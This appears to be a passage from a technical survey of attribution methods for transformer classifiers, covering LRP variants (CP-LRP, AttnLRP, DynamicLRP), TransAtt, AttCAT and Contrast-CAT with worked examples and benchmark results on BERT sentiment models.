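The logit is 1.00 + 0.07 − 0.20 = 0.87. The comma receives by far the most attention, although almost all of the logit comes from *not*.

The last column already adds up to the logit. But the attention weights also depend on the input, through the query of [CLS] and the keys of the three tokens, and gradient × input gives relevance to these as well. For a single readout with logit $y$, Ali and colleagues' result becomes

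$$\text{total relevance}=y+2\,\mathrm{Cov}_\alpha(s,v)$$

where $s$ are the matches, $v$ the value contributions and $\mathrm{Cov}_\alpha$ their covariance, with each token counted according to its attention weight. The factor of 2 is there because the query and the keys each receive the covariance once. Here it is −0.476, so the total is 0.87 − 0.95 = −0.08. Gradient × input would explain a positive logit with scores that add up to slightly less than zero. The error vanishes only if the matches and the values are uncorrelated, which is unlikely because both come from the same token vectors.

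LayerNorm loses far more. The relevance that remains after gradient × input has passed through it is the fraction

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant that LayerNorm itself adds to the variance. With a variance of 1 and a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, about a millionth is left. The reason is that LayerNorm divides a vector by its own standard deviation, so doubling every entry changes nothing, and the sum of gradient × input measures precisely the effect of scaling all the entries together.

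The vector (1, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so LayerNorm turns it into (−1, 1). If the logit is twice the second entry of this output, it is 2. LayerNorm also turns (2, 6) and (1, 3.1) into (−1, 1). Small changes to either input entry therefore don't affect the logit, so both gradients are zero and both entries get a score of zero, even though the logit is 2. Vectors with more entries can have non-zero scores, but the scores still add up to almost zero.

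### Holding the weights and the norm constant

Ali and colleagues repair both components by treating part of each as a constant during the backward pass. In the attention head, they hold the attention weights constant, as if the head were a linear layer with weights 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The epsilon rule then assigns 1.0, 0.07 and −0.2 to the three tokens and no relevance to the queries and keys. In LayerNorm, they hold the standard deviation constant. The logit in the two-entry example is then the second entry minus the first, so the entries get −1 and 3, which add up to 2.

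This variant, called CP-LRP for conservative propagation, needs very little code. Neural network libraries have a command, usually named "detach", that makes the gradient calculation treat a quantity as fixed. Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights and the standard deviations, then run ordinary gradient × input. In their tests, an explanation took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.017 for the unmodified method, because there are fewer gradients to calculate.

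They checked conservation on a sentiment classifier and on a transformer that classifies handwritten digits represented as graphs. With the repairs, the token scores added up to roughly the output, and they attributed the remaining gap to the model's bias terms. With plain gradient × input on the digits, the sums were almost inversely related to the outputs.

The LayerNorm repair seems to matter more than the attention repair. In one test, Ali and colleagues started from a text of only [UNK] tokens, restored the real tokens in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On a dataset of hateful tweets, gradient × input scored 0.772. Repairing only attention raised this to 0.797, repairing only LayerNorm to 0.829, and repairing both to 0.838. This fits the theory, since nearly all the relevance disappears at LayerNorm.

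Arras and colleagues found that early code, including that of Ali and colleagues, also failed to conserve relevance in the feed-forward layer, because it used ordinary gradients for the activation function. BERT's activation function is GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. At an input of 1, its value is 0.84 and its slope is 1.08, so gradient × input multiplies the relevance by 1.29. At an input of −1, it multiplies the relevance by −0.53, reversing its sign. The activation function has only one input, and passing all the relevance to that input avoids both errors. Two programs that implement CP-LRP's attention rule can therefore produce different maps if they handle the activation function differently.

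### Why removing the comma raises the logit

In CP-LRP, a token's relevance is its weight times its value. Masking one token at a time gives the leave-one-out effects for the same readout. The softmax redistributes the masked token's weight among the others. Without the comma, for example, *not* and *film* keep their ratio of 2 to 1, so their weights rise to 0.67 and 0.33.

| Token | CP-LRP relevance | Logit without the token | Leave-one-out effect |
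|---|---|---|---|
| *not* | 1.00 | −0.16 | 1.03 |
| comma | 0.07 | 2.67 | −1.80 |
| *film* | −0.20 | 1.19 | −0.32 |

The two measures agree in sign and roughly in size for *not* and *film*, but disagree completely for the comma. The comma's relevance is slightly positive because its value vector adds 0.07 to the logit. But it receives 70 per cent of the attention, and removing it shifts most of that attention to *not*, which triples the logit.

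For any token $j$ in this readout, the leave-one-out effect is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(v_j-y)$$

Its sign depends on whether the token's value contribution is above or below the current logit. The CP-LRP relevance, $\alpha_jv_j$, has the same sign as the value contribution itself. The two signs therefore differ for every token whose value contribution lies between zero and the logit, such as the comma, whose contribution is 0.1 when the logit is 0.87.

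Both numbers are correct, but they measure different interventions. If the comma's value vector were set to zero and the attention weights stayed the same, the logit would fall by exactly 0.07, as CP-LRP reports. Masking is closer to what people mean when they ask what the model would have done without the comma. The example reflects a real pattern in BERT, where [SEP] and punctuation often combine large attention weights with short value vectors. In a full model, though, masking redistributes the weights in every layer, and the effects can partly cancel out.

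### Sending relevance through the attention weights

A token can affect the prediction by changing the attention weights, but CP-LRP gives it no relevance for that effect. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, propagates relevance through the attention weights as well as the values.

Each term in a head's output is an attention weight times a value. When a neuron is the product of $N$ factors, AttnLRP gives each factor $1/N$ of its relevance. This equals the factors' Shapley values if an absent factor counts as zero, because the product is zero unless all the factors are present. Weight and value therefore get half each. For the full matrices, with output $O=AV$, the share of weight $A_{ji}$ is

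$$R(A_{ji})=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2O_{jp}+\varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp})$$

and the share of each value entry $V_{ip}$ has the same form, with the sum running over $j$.

The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax to the matches. For one row with matches $s_i$ and weights $\alpha_i$, the rule is

$$R(s_i)=s_i\Bigl(R(\alpha_i)-\alpha_i\sum_kR(\alpha_k)\Bigr)$$

Arras and colleagues show that this is the same as gradient × input for the softmax. It does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that softmax returns equal weights of $1/N$ even when all its inputs are zero, so it has a kind of built-in bias, which may absorb relevance. Finally, each match is a product of query and key entries, which again get half the relevance each.

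In the three-token example, the values and the weights each start with half of the relevance:

| Token | Through its value | Through its key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *not* | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| comma | 0.035 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| *film* | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The comma now has a negative score, as in the leave-one-out test, because the rule includes the effect of attention to the comma reducing attention to *not*. The [CLS] query gets another −0.12. These scores add up to 0.20, so the softmax has absorbed 0.67 of the original 0.87.

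However, the negative sign can change even when the model's output doesn't. Softmax depends only on the differences between the matches, but the AttnLRP rule multiplies by the matches themselves. Lowering all three by 2 would leave the attention weights, the logit and the leave-one-out effects unchanged. But if the shift came from the token vectors, *not* would get 0.23, and the comma and *film* would get 0.04 each. If it came from a bias in the keys, the difference would be assigned to the bias.

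You et al. identify a related weakness. The softmax rule uses the slope at the current matches, which describes the effect of a small change, but removing a token can change the attention weights a lot. In the example, the weight on *not* rises from 0.2 to 0.67.

Neither AttnLRP nor CP-LRP has done better in every test. Achtibat and colleagues compared them on next-word prediction with LLaMA 2 by measuring the area between the curves for removing the least and the most relevant tokens first, where a larger area is better. AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP 7.85. Arras and colleagues tested whether the subject of a sentence was among the two most relevant tokens when a model chose between a singular and a plural verb. With BERT-base, it was in 77.5 per cent of cases for AttnLRP and 68.8 per cent for CP-LRP. With the smallest GPT-2, CP-LRP did better, at 73.8 per cent against 70.5 per cent for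 AttnLRP, and they could not explain why. On fine-tuned BERT classifiers, You and colleagues found that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out effects than AttnLRP did.

### One function, two sets of scores

Splitting a product equally has a more basic problem, which You and colleagues proved in 2025 with the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A network can compute this product in two ways.

If a model multiplies 2 by 3 and then multiplies the result by 4, AttnLRP first splits the output's relevance of 24 equally between the intermediate product and the 4, giving each 12. It then splits the intermediate product's 12 equally between the 2 and the 3. The relevance scores for 2, 3 and 4 are therefore 6, 6 and 12.

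If the network first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 receives 12 and the other 12 is split equally between the 3 and the 4, so the scores are (12, 6, 6).

The two networks have the same output and the same gradients for every input, but under LRP the most important factor is the 4 in one and the 2 in the other. LRP therefore violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same explanation. Leave-one-out effects satisfy this requirement because they depend only on outputs. Earlier work had shown that LRP violates it for other kinds of layer, and this proof extends the result to the products in attention.

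A standard attention head does not allow this regrouping, because it applies the softmax to the product of queries and keys before multiplying by the values. You et al. therefore tested linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so the output can be computed as $(QK^\top)V$ or as $Q(K^\top V)$. They built two small networks with identical weights that differed only in this order, and used them to classify 14 × 14 pixel images of handwritten digits. Both were 85 per cent accurate.

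The correlation between the AttnLRP scores of the two networks was 0.79, whereas leave-one-out and integrated gradients each gave the two networks identical scores. AttnLRP's correlation with the leave-one-out effects was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with those effects, so invariance alone does not make a method agree with removal. The results show that the problem in the proof also occurs in trained networks, but the figures do not carry over to BERT because these were tiny image models without a softmax.

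As a remedy, You and colleagues suggest "canonizing" the attention block, which means treating a larger part of it as a single operation when passing relevance back. Researchers already do this in image networks by merging a normalisation layer with the layer before it. The idea works for the product of three numbers. If the network's two multiplications are treated as one operation with three factors, AttnLRP's own rule gives each factor a relevance of 8, however the factors are grouped. A real attention block would need a rule that also covers the softmax. You and colleagues did not derive one, and they list the lack of a worked-out remedy among their study's limitations.

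### Relevance for positions

Ali and colleagues calculate relevance for BERT's whole input vector, so a token's score combines the contributions of the word and its position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, separate the two. For the word vector $E_i$ and the position vector $P_i$ of token $i$, they apply the epsilon rule to the addition, entry by entry:

$$R(P_i)=P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i+E_i+\varepsilon}$$

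where $z_i$ is the sum. If an entry is 3 in the word vector and 1 in the position vector and has a relevance of 2, the word gets 1.5 and the position 0.5. Bakish and colleagues prove that scores based on the word vectors alone break conservation. In three versions of DeiT, a transformer for images, positions accounted for 16.8, 22.4 and 9.2 per cent of the relevance.

Many newer models have no position vectors at the input. With rotary position encoding, they instead rotate every query and key in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues treat these rotations as additional inputs, one set per layer. Each rotation is a matrix that multiplies a query or key, so by AttnLRP's equal split it gets half of that vector's relevance:

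$$R(\text{rotation}_i)=\tfrac12R(\tilde Q_i)+\tfrac12R(\tilde K_i)$$

where $\tilde Q_i$ and $\tilde K_i$ are the rotated query and key. The token's final score adds up its word relevance and its position relevance from all the layers.

To illustrate the need for such a rule, they construct a head whose output depends only on position and show that earlier rules give every token zero relevance. But their calculation leaves out the softmax, which would make the weights add up to 1. Since all the values in the example are the same, the output would then not depend on position.

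In a test on multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3, Bakish and colleagues restored tokens in order of relevance and measured the area under the resulting curve. AttnLRP scored 0.365, the position scores alone 0.374, and the combination 0.377. They take this as evidence that earlier methods missed an important signal. That may be true, but the rotation in rotary encoding gets half of the relevance of the query or key whether or not the position made any difference, so a word that matters to the attention pattern also raises the score of its position.

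Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules conserve total relevance, but they compute the final scores by adding up only the positive entries. The scores therefore no longer sum to the logit, and they cannot mark a word as evidence against the class.

### Rules for operations instead of layers

Every new kind of layer needs a new LRP rule, and software that works layer by layer has to be adapted to each architecture. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) avoid this in *Always Keep Your Promises* with DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Software for training neural networks already records these operations in a graph to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP passes relevance backward through the same graph, without changes to the model.

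The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. For the addition $c=a+b$, the gradients are 1 whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, so the software does not store them, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance. When DynamicLRP reaches such an addition, it creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds an operation whose values are stored. It recalculates $a$ and $b$ from those values and then completes the postponed division. Residual connections can leave two branches waiting for each other, in which case the program temporarily departs from its usual order.

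With rules for 47 types of operation, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the graphs of 15 models for text, images and sound, including all 1,461 in RoBERTa-large. An operation counts as covered if it has a rule, but a different rule might give a different map. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias divide relevance in proportion to absolute values. If $a$ is 3, $b$ is −1 and the relevance is 2, they give 1.5 to $a$ and 0.5 to $b$, whereas the epsilon rule gives 3 and −1. Both rules conserve the total, but in a residual connection the choice between them determines whether the attention path counts for or against the prediction.

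DynamicLRP also leaves the choice of attention rules to the user. Lee and Millan Arias enabled the AttnLRP rules for one of their two language models but not for the other, RoBERTa-large. On an image transformer, they skipped the softmax, as CP-LRP does, and scored 1.46 in a removal test, the same as the AttnLRP software. DynamicLRP ran faster, at 9.7 images a second against 6.0, but needed 1.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.96.

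### Several algorithms under one name

A study that reports results for "LRP" may therefore mean any of several calculations. Even the rule for linear layers varies. The gamma rule increases positive contributions before dividing the relevance:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_kx_k(w_{kj}+\gamma w_{kj}^+)}\,R_j$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. For positive inputs with contributions of 6 and −4 and a relevance of 2, setting $\gamma=1$ gives 3 and −1 instead of 6 and −4. Achtibat and colleagues use the gamma rule for image transformers, where the epsilon rule produces noisy maps, and the epsilon rule for language models. In their removal test on an image transformer, switching from epsilon to gamma raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP, also with gamma, scored 6.19. The choice of rule for the linear layers thus mattered far more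 there than the choice between the two attention rules.

Partial LRP stops before relevance reaches the input words. Voita and colleagues adapted LRP to translation models in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) to find out which attention heads mattered. They didn't need scores for the input words, so they ended the calculation at the encoder layer they were studying. When partial LRP is used to score tokens, it usually passes relevance from the logit back to the last layer's attention and uses the result as the map. The scores depend on the class, but like raw attention they apply to positions in the last layer, not words. In BERT-base, full LRP would continue through the eleven layers below and divide each position's relevance among the words it came from.

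Other methods use LRP as one step, such as TransAtt, which combines the LRP relevance of the attention weights with gradients and then applies rollout. Arras and colleagues exclude TransAtt from their comparison of LRP variants because it does not conserve relevance layer by layer within attention, but rescales afterwards to restore the total.

Researchers still disagree about which attention rule to use. *HiLRP* (September 2026), a method for image transformers, builds on AttnLRP but requires strict conservation at every step. It therefore returns to CP-LRP's rule, which sends no relevance through the attention weights.

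## Scores that carry a sign and depend on the class

A BERT classifier labels the sentence "I do not like this movie" as negative. *AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) explains this prediction with scores of 0.72 for *not*, −0.37 for *like*, −0.27 for *this*, and values closer to zero for the other words. The positive score means *not* counts towards "negative", and the minus sign means *like* counts against it. Without the minus sign, a reader would see two strongly coloured words and probably conclude that both led the model to "negative".

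A method gives signed scores if it separates evidence for a class from evidence against it. The method is class-specific if its map changes when the user asks about another class. For this sentence, a map for "positive" should rank *like* above *not*. A map that is the same for both classes cannot explain why the model chose one over the other.

Raw attention and attention rollout produce scores that are never negative. The scores are also the same for every class, because both methods stop before the classification layer, where the classes first differ.

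| Method | Scores can be negative | Map depends on the class |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, attention rollout | No | No |
| TransAtt | No | Yes |
| CP-LRP, AttnLRP | Yes | Yes |
| AttCAT, Contrast-CAT | Yes | Yes |
| Leave-one-out effect | Yes | Yes |

Even a signed score for one logit can mislead. If a word adds 1 to the logits of both classes, it gets a positive score in both maps but does not change the probabilities. Explaining the difference between the two logits avoids this. Chefer and colleagues mention LRP variants for image classifiers that similarly contrast the map of one class with those of all the others.

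### TransAtt step by step

TransAtt is the method that Chefer and colleagues proposed as a replacement for raw attention and rollout. It has five steps:

1. Give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and all other classes 0, and pass this relevance backward through the network. In linear layers, only positive contributions receive a share.
2. In every layer $b$ and every head, record the relevance $R^{(b)}$ that arrives at each attention weight.
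3. Calculate the gradient $\nabla A^{(b)}$ of the class's score with respect to the same weights.
4. Multiply relevance and gradient entry by entry, replace negative results with zero, average over the heads, and add the identity matrix.
5. Multiply the matrices of all $L$ layers, as in rollout, and use the [CLS] row without the special tokens.

In symbols, with $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, $\mathbb{E}_h$ for the average over heads and $+$ for the removal of negatives,

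$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\mathbb{E}_h\bigl[(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)})^{+}\bigr],\qquad C=\bar A^{(L)}\cdots\bar A^{(1)}$$

The first step needs a correction at two kinds of operation. When a head multiplies attention weights by values, the basic rule gives the full relevance to each factor, which doubles the total. At a residual connection the total stays the same, but branches that nearly cancel get very large shares, as under the epsilon rule. For example, branches of 6 and −5 split a relevance of 1 into 6 and −5. TransAtt therefore rescales the two factors or branches in proportion to the absolute size of their totals, which gives 6/11 and 5/11 in this example. This keeps the numbers small and restores the total, but it also changes the second branch's relevance from −5 to 0.45, so some sign information is lost before step 4.

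The three-token readout from the discussion of LRP, whose logit was 0.87, illustrates step 4. The gradient for each attention weight is that token's value contribution, and the weights receive half of the initial relevance of 1.

| Token | Attention weight | Gradient | Relevance of the weight | Relevance × gradient | Weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *not* | 0.2 | 5 | 0.57 | 2.87 | 1.00 |
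| comma | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| *film* | 0.1 | −2 | −0.11 | 0.23 | −0.20 |

TransAtt ranks *not* far ahead of the comma, which raw attention would rank first. But *film* lowers the logit and still gets a positive score, because its relevance and gradient are both negative. Step 4 removes entries whose relevance and gradient have opposite signs, and these are not necessarily the entries that lower the logit. In a full model, the relevance passes through many more operations, so the example does not show how often this happens.

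The last column follows a simpler version of the method. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, wanted a method that also works for models that combine text with images. They replaced the relevance with the attention weight and kept the gradient and the removal of negatives. In the example, *film* gets −0.20, which the method sets to zero. The scores are otherwise the same as those of CP-LRP, which keeps the negative one.

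### What dropping the negatives gains and loses

If one head has an entry of 1 for a token and another has −1, the token's average score is zero. Setting the negative entry to zero first gives an average of 0.5. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) gives this reason for the same step in Grad-SAM, a method that multiplies attention weights by their positive gradients and averages over all heads and layers. Setting negative entries to zero also helps when multiplying across layers, because two negative entries along a path would otherwise produce a positive score.

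Cancellation is sometimes correct. If two heads push the logit in opposite directions by the same amount, the token's net effect through them is zero. Chefer and colleagues criticise rollout for giving high scores to tokens whose contributions should have cancelled out, but removing negative values before averaging across heads can also give such tokens high scores.

A score of zero also becomes ambiguous, since the word may be irrelevant or may count against the class. Explaining the other class too recovers some of the missing information. In one film review, BERT's tokenizer split *joyless* into *joy* and *less*, and Chefer and colleagues found that TransAtt marked the two pieces as support for opposite labels. Explaining the other class works best when there are only two. A classifier with five diagnostic categories needs five maps, and a word that lowers one logit without raising any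 other might not appear in any of them.

Papers classify TransAtt differently because it combines parts of different methods. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) lists it under LRP, while *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) discusses it among attention-based techniques. Both labels are reasonable, since LRP supplies the relevance of the attention weights and rollout turns it into token scores. These scores do not add up to the logit, and TransAtt does not use the relevance that reaches the input vectors. A good result for TransAtt is therefore not evidence for CP-LRP or AttnLRP. Newer methods labelled "LRP" can also use rollout. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2024) restricts LRP to heads that follow certain grammatical relations or fixed positions,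 and then applies TransAtt's last two steps.

### AttCAT and Contrast-CAT

AttCAT keeps the negative scores. It multiplies each token's vector in each layer by the gradient of the class's logit, adds up the entries, weights the result by the attention to that token, and sums over the layers:

$$\mathrm{AttCAT}_i=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bar\alpha_i^{(l)}\,\bigl(x_i^{(l)}\cdot\nabla x_i^{(l)}\bigr)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $\bar\alpha_i^{(l)}$ is its attention weight, averaged over heads. The gradient makes the score depend on the class, and the product of the gradient and the vector can be positive or negative. For *not* in the example sentence, the first two layers contribute 0.33 of the total 0.72.

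Qiang and colleagues add the layers instead of multiplying them because the product was close to zero for every word. They attribute this to the vectors becoming more alike in deeper layers. A simpler explanation for part of it is that the classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector, so the gradients at all other positions in the last layer are zero, and so is any product that includes them. Adding avoids this, but it counts a token's contribution once in every layer, so the scores are not shares of the logit. Like raw attention, the method also scores positions rather than words.

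Han and colleagues argue that the vectors contain features unrelated to the class, which the gradient does not fully filter out. In the review "It is very slow.", which BERT labelled negative, AttCAT failed to pick out *slow*. Their method, Contrast-CAT, subtracts a reference vector $r_i^{(l)}$ before multiplying by the gradient:

$$I_i=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bar\alpha_i^{(l)}\,\bigl((x_i^{(l)}-r_i^{(l)})\cdot\nabla x_i^{(l)}\bigr)$$

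The references come from training texts that score below 0.001 for the class in question. For the slow film, one reference was "It is a whole lot of fun". Features that the two texts share should largely cancel out, leaving those that distinguish a negative review from a positive one. With these references, *slow* got the highest score.

Contrast-CAT makes one map for each of 30 references, runs a deletion test on every map, and averages only those that clearly outperform the rest. In an ablation, this selection accounted for more than half of the gain in AOPC, so Contrast-CAT has an advantage in any comparison based on deletion.

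### Comparing the maps for two classes

To test whether a method is class-specific, Han and colleagues made two maps of each text, one per class, and calculated Kendall's τ between the two rankings of tokens. A value of 1 means the class made no difference to the ranking. They used BERT-base on four two-class review datasets, taking 2,000 texts from the larger test sets and all of SST-2's.

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
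|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention rollout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partial LRP | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Full LRP, older rules | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| TransAtt | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| AttCAT | below 0.05 | below 0.05 | below 0.05 | below 0.05 |
| Contrast-CAT | below 0.05 | below 0.05 | below 0.05 | below 0.05 |

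The values for raw attention and rollout follow from their definitions. Partial LRP starts from the logit of one class, but its maps for the two classes are almost the same. Chefer and colleagues saw this in individual reviews, where partial LRP highlighted positive and negative words together. Full LRP does better, but the version tested here dates from 2017, before CP-LRP and AttnLRP, so these figures do not apply to the newer rules.

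Grad-SAM doesn't use LRP, but its results are close to TransAtt's. This suggests that TransAtt's class-specificity comes mostly from the gradients, not from the relevance it multiplies them by.

Qiang and colleagues' earlier results were similar on reviews but more mixed on sentence pairs. AttCAT did better on MNLI, with a value of 0.02 against 0.34 for TransAtt. On QQP, a dataset of question pairs that may be duplicates, TransAtt did better, with 0.22 against 0.35 for AttCAT.

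Only τ values near 1 are easy to interpret, because both papers define the test as a correlation between two lists of token positions, sorted by score, instead of between the scores themselves. With just *not*, *like* and *movie*, numbered 1, 2 and 3, the scores for "negative" give the order 1, 3, 2. If the map for "positive" reversed every sign, the order would be 2, 3, 1. The two sets of scores would then have a τ of −1, but the two lists of positions would have a τ of 0.33. In long texts, the τ between the lists would average near zero after a complete reversal, as it would for two unrelated rankings. A result below 0.05 therefore shows that the maps differ, but not that evidence for one class became evidence against the other.

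A method that assigned new random scores for each class would also pass. Two methods based on the gradients of attention weights passed, even though removing the tokens they scored lowest harmed the prediction far more than removing the tokens they scored highest.

### Why LRP can ignore the class

Some LRP rules pass on only positive contributions, and with enough layers their maps become nearly independent of the class. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traces this to the multiplication of non-negative matrices. Such multiplication also makes the rows of rollout grow alike, as in the two-token example, where two different rows became almost identical after 12 layers. Relevance that starts from two different classes converges in the same way.

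Sixt and colleagues confirmed the effect in image classifiers. With a positive-only rule, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were almost identical. For most of the modified backpropagation methods they tested, randomizing the weights of the last layers barely changed the map, apart from sometimes reversing its sign. The epsilon rule with $\varepsilon=0$ avoids the problem in simple ReLU networks, where it equals gradient × input. Sixt and colleagues conclude that negative relevance is crucial for producing different maps for different classes. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a different explanation of the effect that does not require non-negative matrices, so allowing negative scores may not be enough in every network.

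TransAtt also passes relevance through linear layers by a rule that keeps only positive contributions, and it multiplies non-negative matrices at the end. Its maps can still differ between classes because the gradients change the matrices.

### Whether the sign is right

A method can produce negative scores and attach them to the wrong tokens. The faithfulness violation test of Liu and colleagues checks the sign for one token per input, the one with the largest score in absolute terms. If $w$ is that token's score and $\Delta C$ the fall in the predicted class's probability when the token is removed, a violation occurs when

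$$w\cdot\Delta C<0$$

In the three-token readout, raw attention fails this test because it ranks the comma first, but removing the comma raises the logit. CP-LRP, AttnLRP and TransAtt rank *not* first, and removing *not* lowers the logit.

Liu and colleagues removed tokens in three ways and averaged the results. They deleted the token, hid it with the attention mask, or replaced it with [MASK]. The table gives the share of inputs with a violation, so lower is better. The first group of models consists mainly of recurrent and convolutional networks with one attention layer, tested on text classification, question answering and questions about images. The second consists of two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answer questions about images.

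| Method | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Raw attention | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Attention × vector length | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Attention × gradient, one layer | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Partial LRP | not applicable | 0.46 |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 0.43 |
| TransAtt | not applicable | 0.27 |
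| Attention × gradient, all layers | not applicable | 0.21 |

Raw attention, rollout and partial LRP were hardly better than random scores on the transformers. TransAtt and its simplified successor (last row) did best, but the top token still had the wrong sign in more than a fifth of cases. The test included no transformer-based text classifiers, so the figures may not carry over to BERT.

Signed scores did not guarantee a good result. Gradient × input, which can give negative scores, was wrong half the time on the transformers. TransAtt never gives negative scores and did much better, because a method without negative scores passes whenever its top token supports the prediction. An ablation on Yelp reviews, using the simpler models, separates the effect of the gradient's sign from that of its size. Raw attention had violations in 31 per cent of cases. Multiplying it by only the gradient's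 size, which leaves all scores positive, reduced this to 15 per cent, using only the sign reduced it to 16 per cent, and using both reduced it to 2 per cent.

Depth may explain part of the gap between the two groups of models. When Liu and colleagues added layers to the simpler networks, violations increased for almost every method. But the transformers also performed a different task, so the table alone does not show how much of the gap comes from the architecture and how much from the data.

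Comprehensiveness and sufficiency largely miss these errors. Inputs with and without violations had very similar scores on both measures, probably because each measure involves many tokens at once, which hides a mistake about the top-ranked token. The violation test, by contrast, is limited to that one token, and it counts a tiny change in probability as much as a large one.

Removing tokens from the lowest score upward tests the negative end of the ranking. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023) point out in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* that if the scores are signed and correct, the logit should rise at first, because the first tokens removed are evidence against the class. They expect the logit to stay level at first if the scores are correct but unsigned. With this removal order, a signed method can therefore achieve a better AOPC than an unsigned one, even if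 both identify the supporting words equally well.

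## Comparisons on single reviews and sentences

Most direct comparisons of these methods use sentiment classifiers trained on either short film-review snippets (SST and its two-class version, SST-2) or full-length IMDB reviews. On both, the newer forms of LRP predict the effects of removing tokens much better than attention rollout does. You et al. (2025) tested these methods on two publicly available BERT-base classifiers, one per dataset.

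| Dataset and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Least relevant first | Most relevant first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| SST, integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| SST, attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |
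| IMDB, integrated gradients | 0.00 | 1.98 | 2.70 | −0.72 |
| IMDB, attention rollout | 0.04 | 2.85 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |

The first column of numbers is the Pearson correlation between a method's scores and the leave-one-out effects in the same text, averaged over texts. The next two columns summarise the output along the deletion curves, one for each removal order, so a larger gap between them is better.

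Rollout's scores are almost unrelated to the leave-one-out effects. Even the best correlation, 0.52 for CP-LRP on SST, means the scores account for only about 27 per cent of the variation in those effects. On IMDB, the figure is about 7 per cent.

The way the maps were scaled may have lowered these correlations. You et al. divide each map's scores by their total so that they sum to 1, which flips the sign of every score when the total is negative. In the three-token readout from the discussion of LRP, the leave-one-out effects add up to −1.09, and CP-LRP's correlation with them is 0.72 before this scaling and −0.72 after it. Unless the code prevents this, texts with negative totals would lower the averages.

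### CP-LRP or AttnLRP

On SST, the better LRP variant depends on the measure. CP-LRP agrees far better with leave-one-out, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger gap between the deletion curves. AttnLRP is better at finding tokens whose removal lowers the output, and CP-LRP is better at finding tokens the classifier doesn't need. On IMDB, CP-LRP is level or ahead on every measure. You et al. write in their introduction that CP-LRP does worse than AttnLRP on insertion and deletion measures, but in their results this is true only of SST.

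CP-LRP's higher correlation is surprising because, in the three-token readout, AttnLRP gave the comma the correct negative sign and CP-LRP did not. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation to its softmax rule, which relies on the slope at the current attention weights. They suggest that this slope is least informative where attention is spread evenly, as it is in several of BERT's middle and later layers.

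To locate the problem, they replaced AttnLRP's attention rule with CP-LRP's in only some of the 12 layers. On SST, switching layer 10 alone raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.32, while switching layer 1 or 12 alone left it at 0.22. Switching layers 7 to 12 together raised it to 0.55, slightly more than switching all 12 layers did. This supports their explanation for short texts.

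The IMDB results are less clear. Switching the first seven to nine layers gave the highest correlation, 0.30. Switching only the last two lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20 but improved the deletion result, widening the gap between the curves from 6.36 to 6.67.

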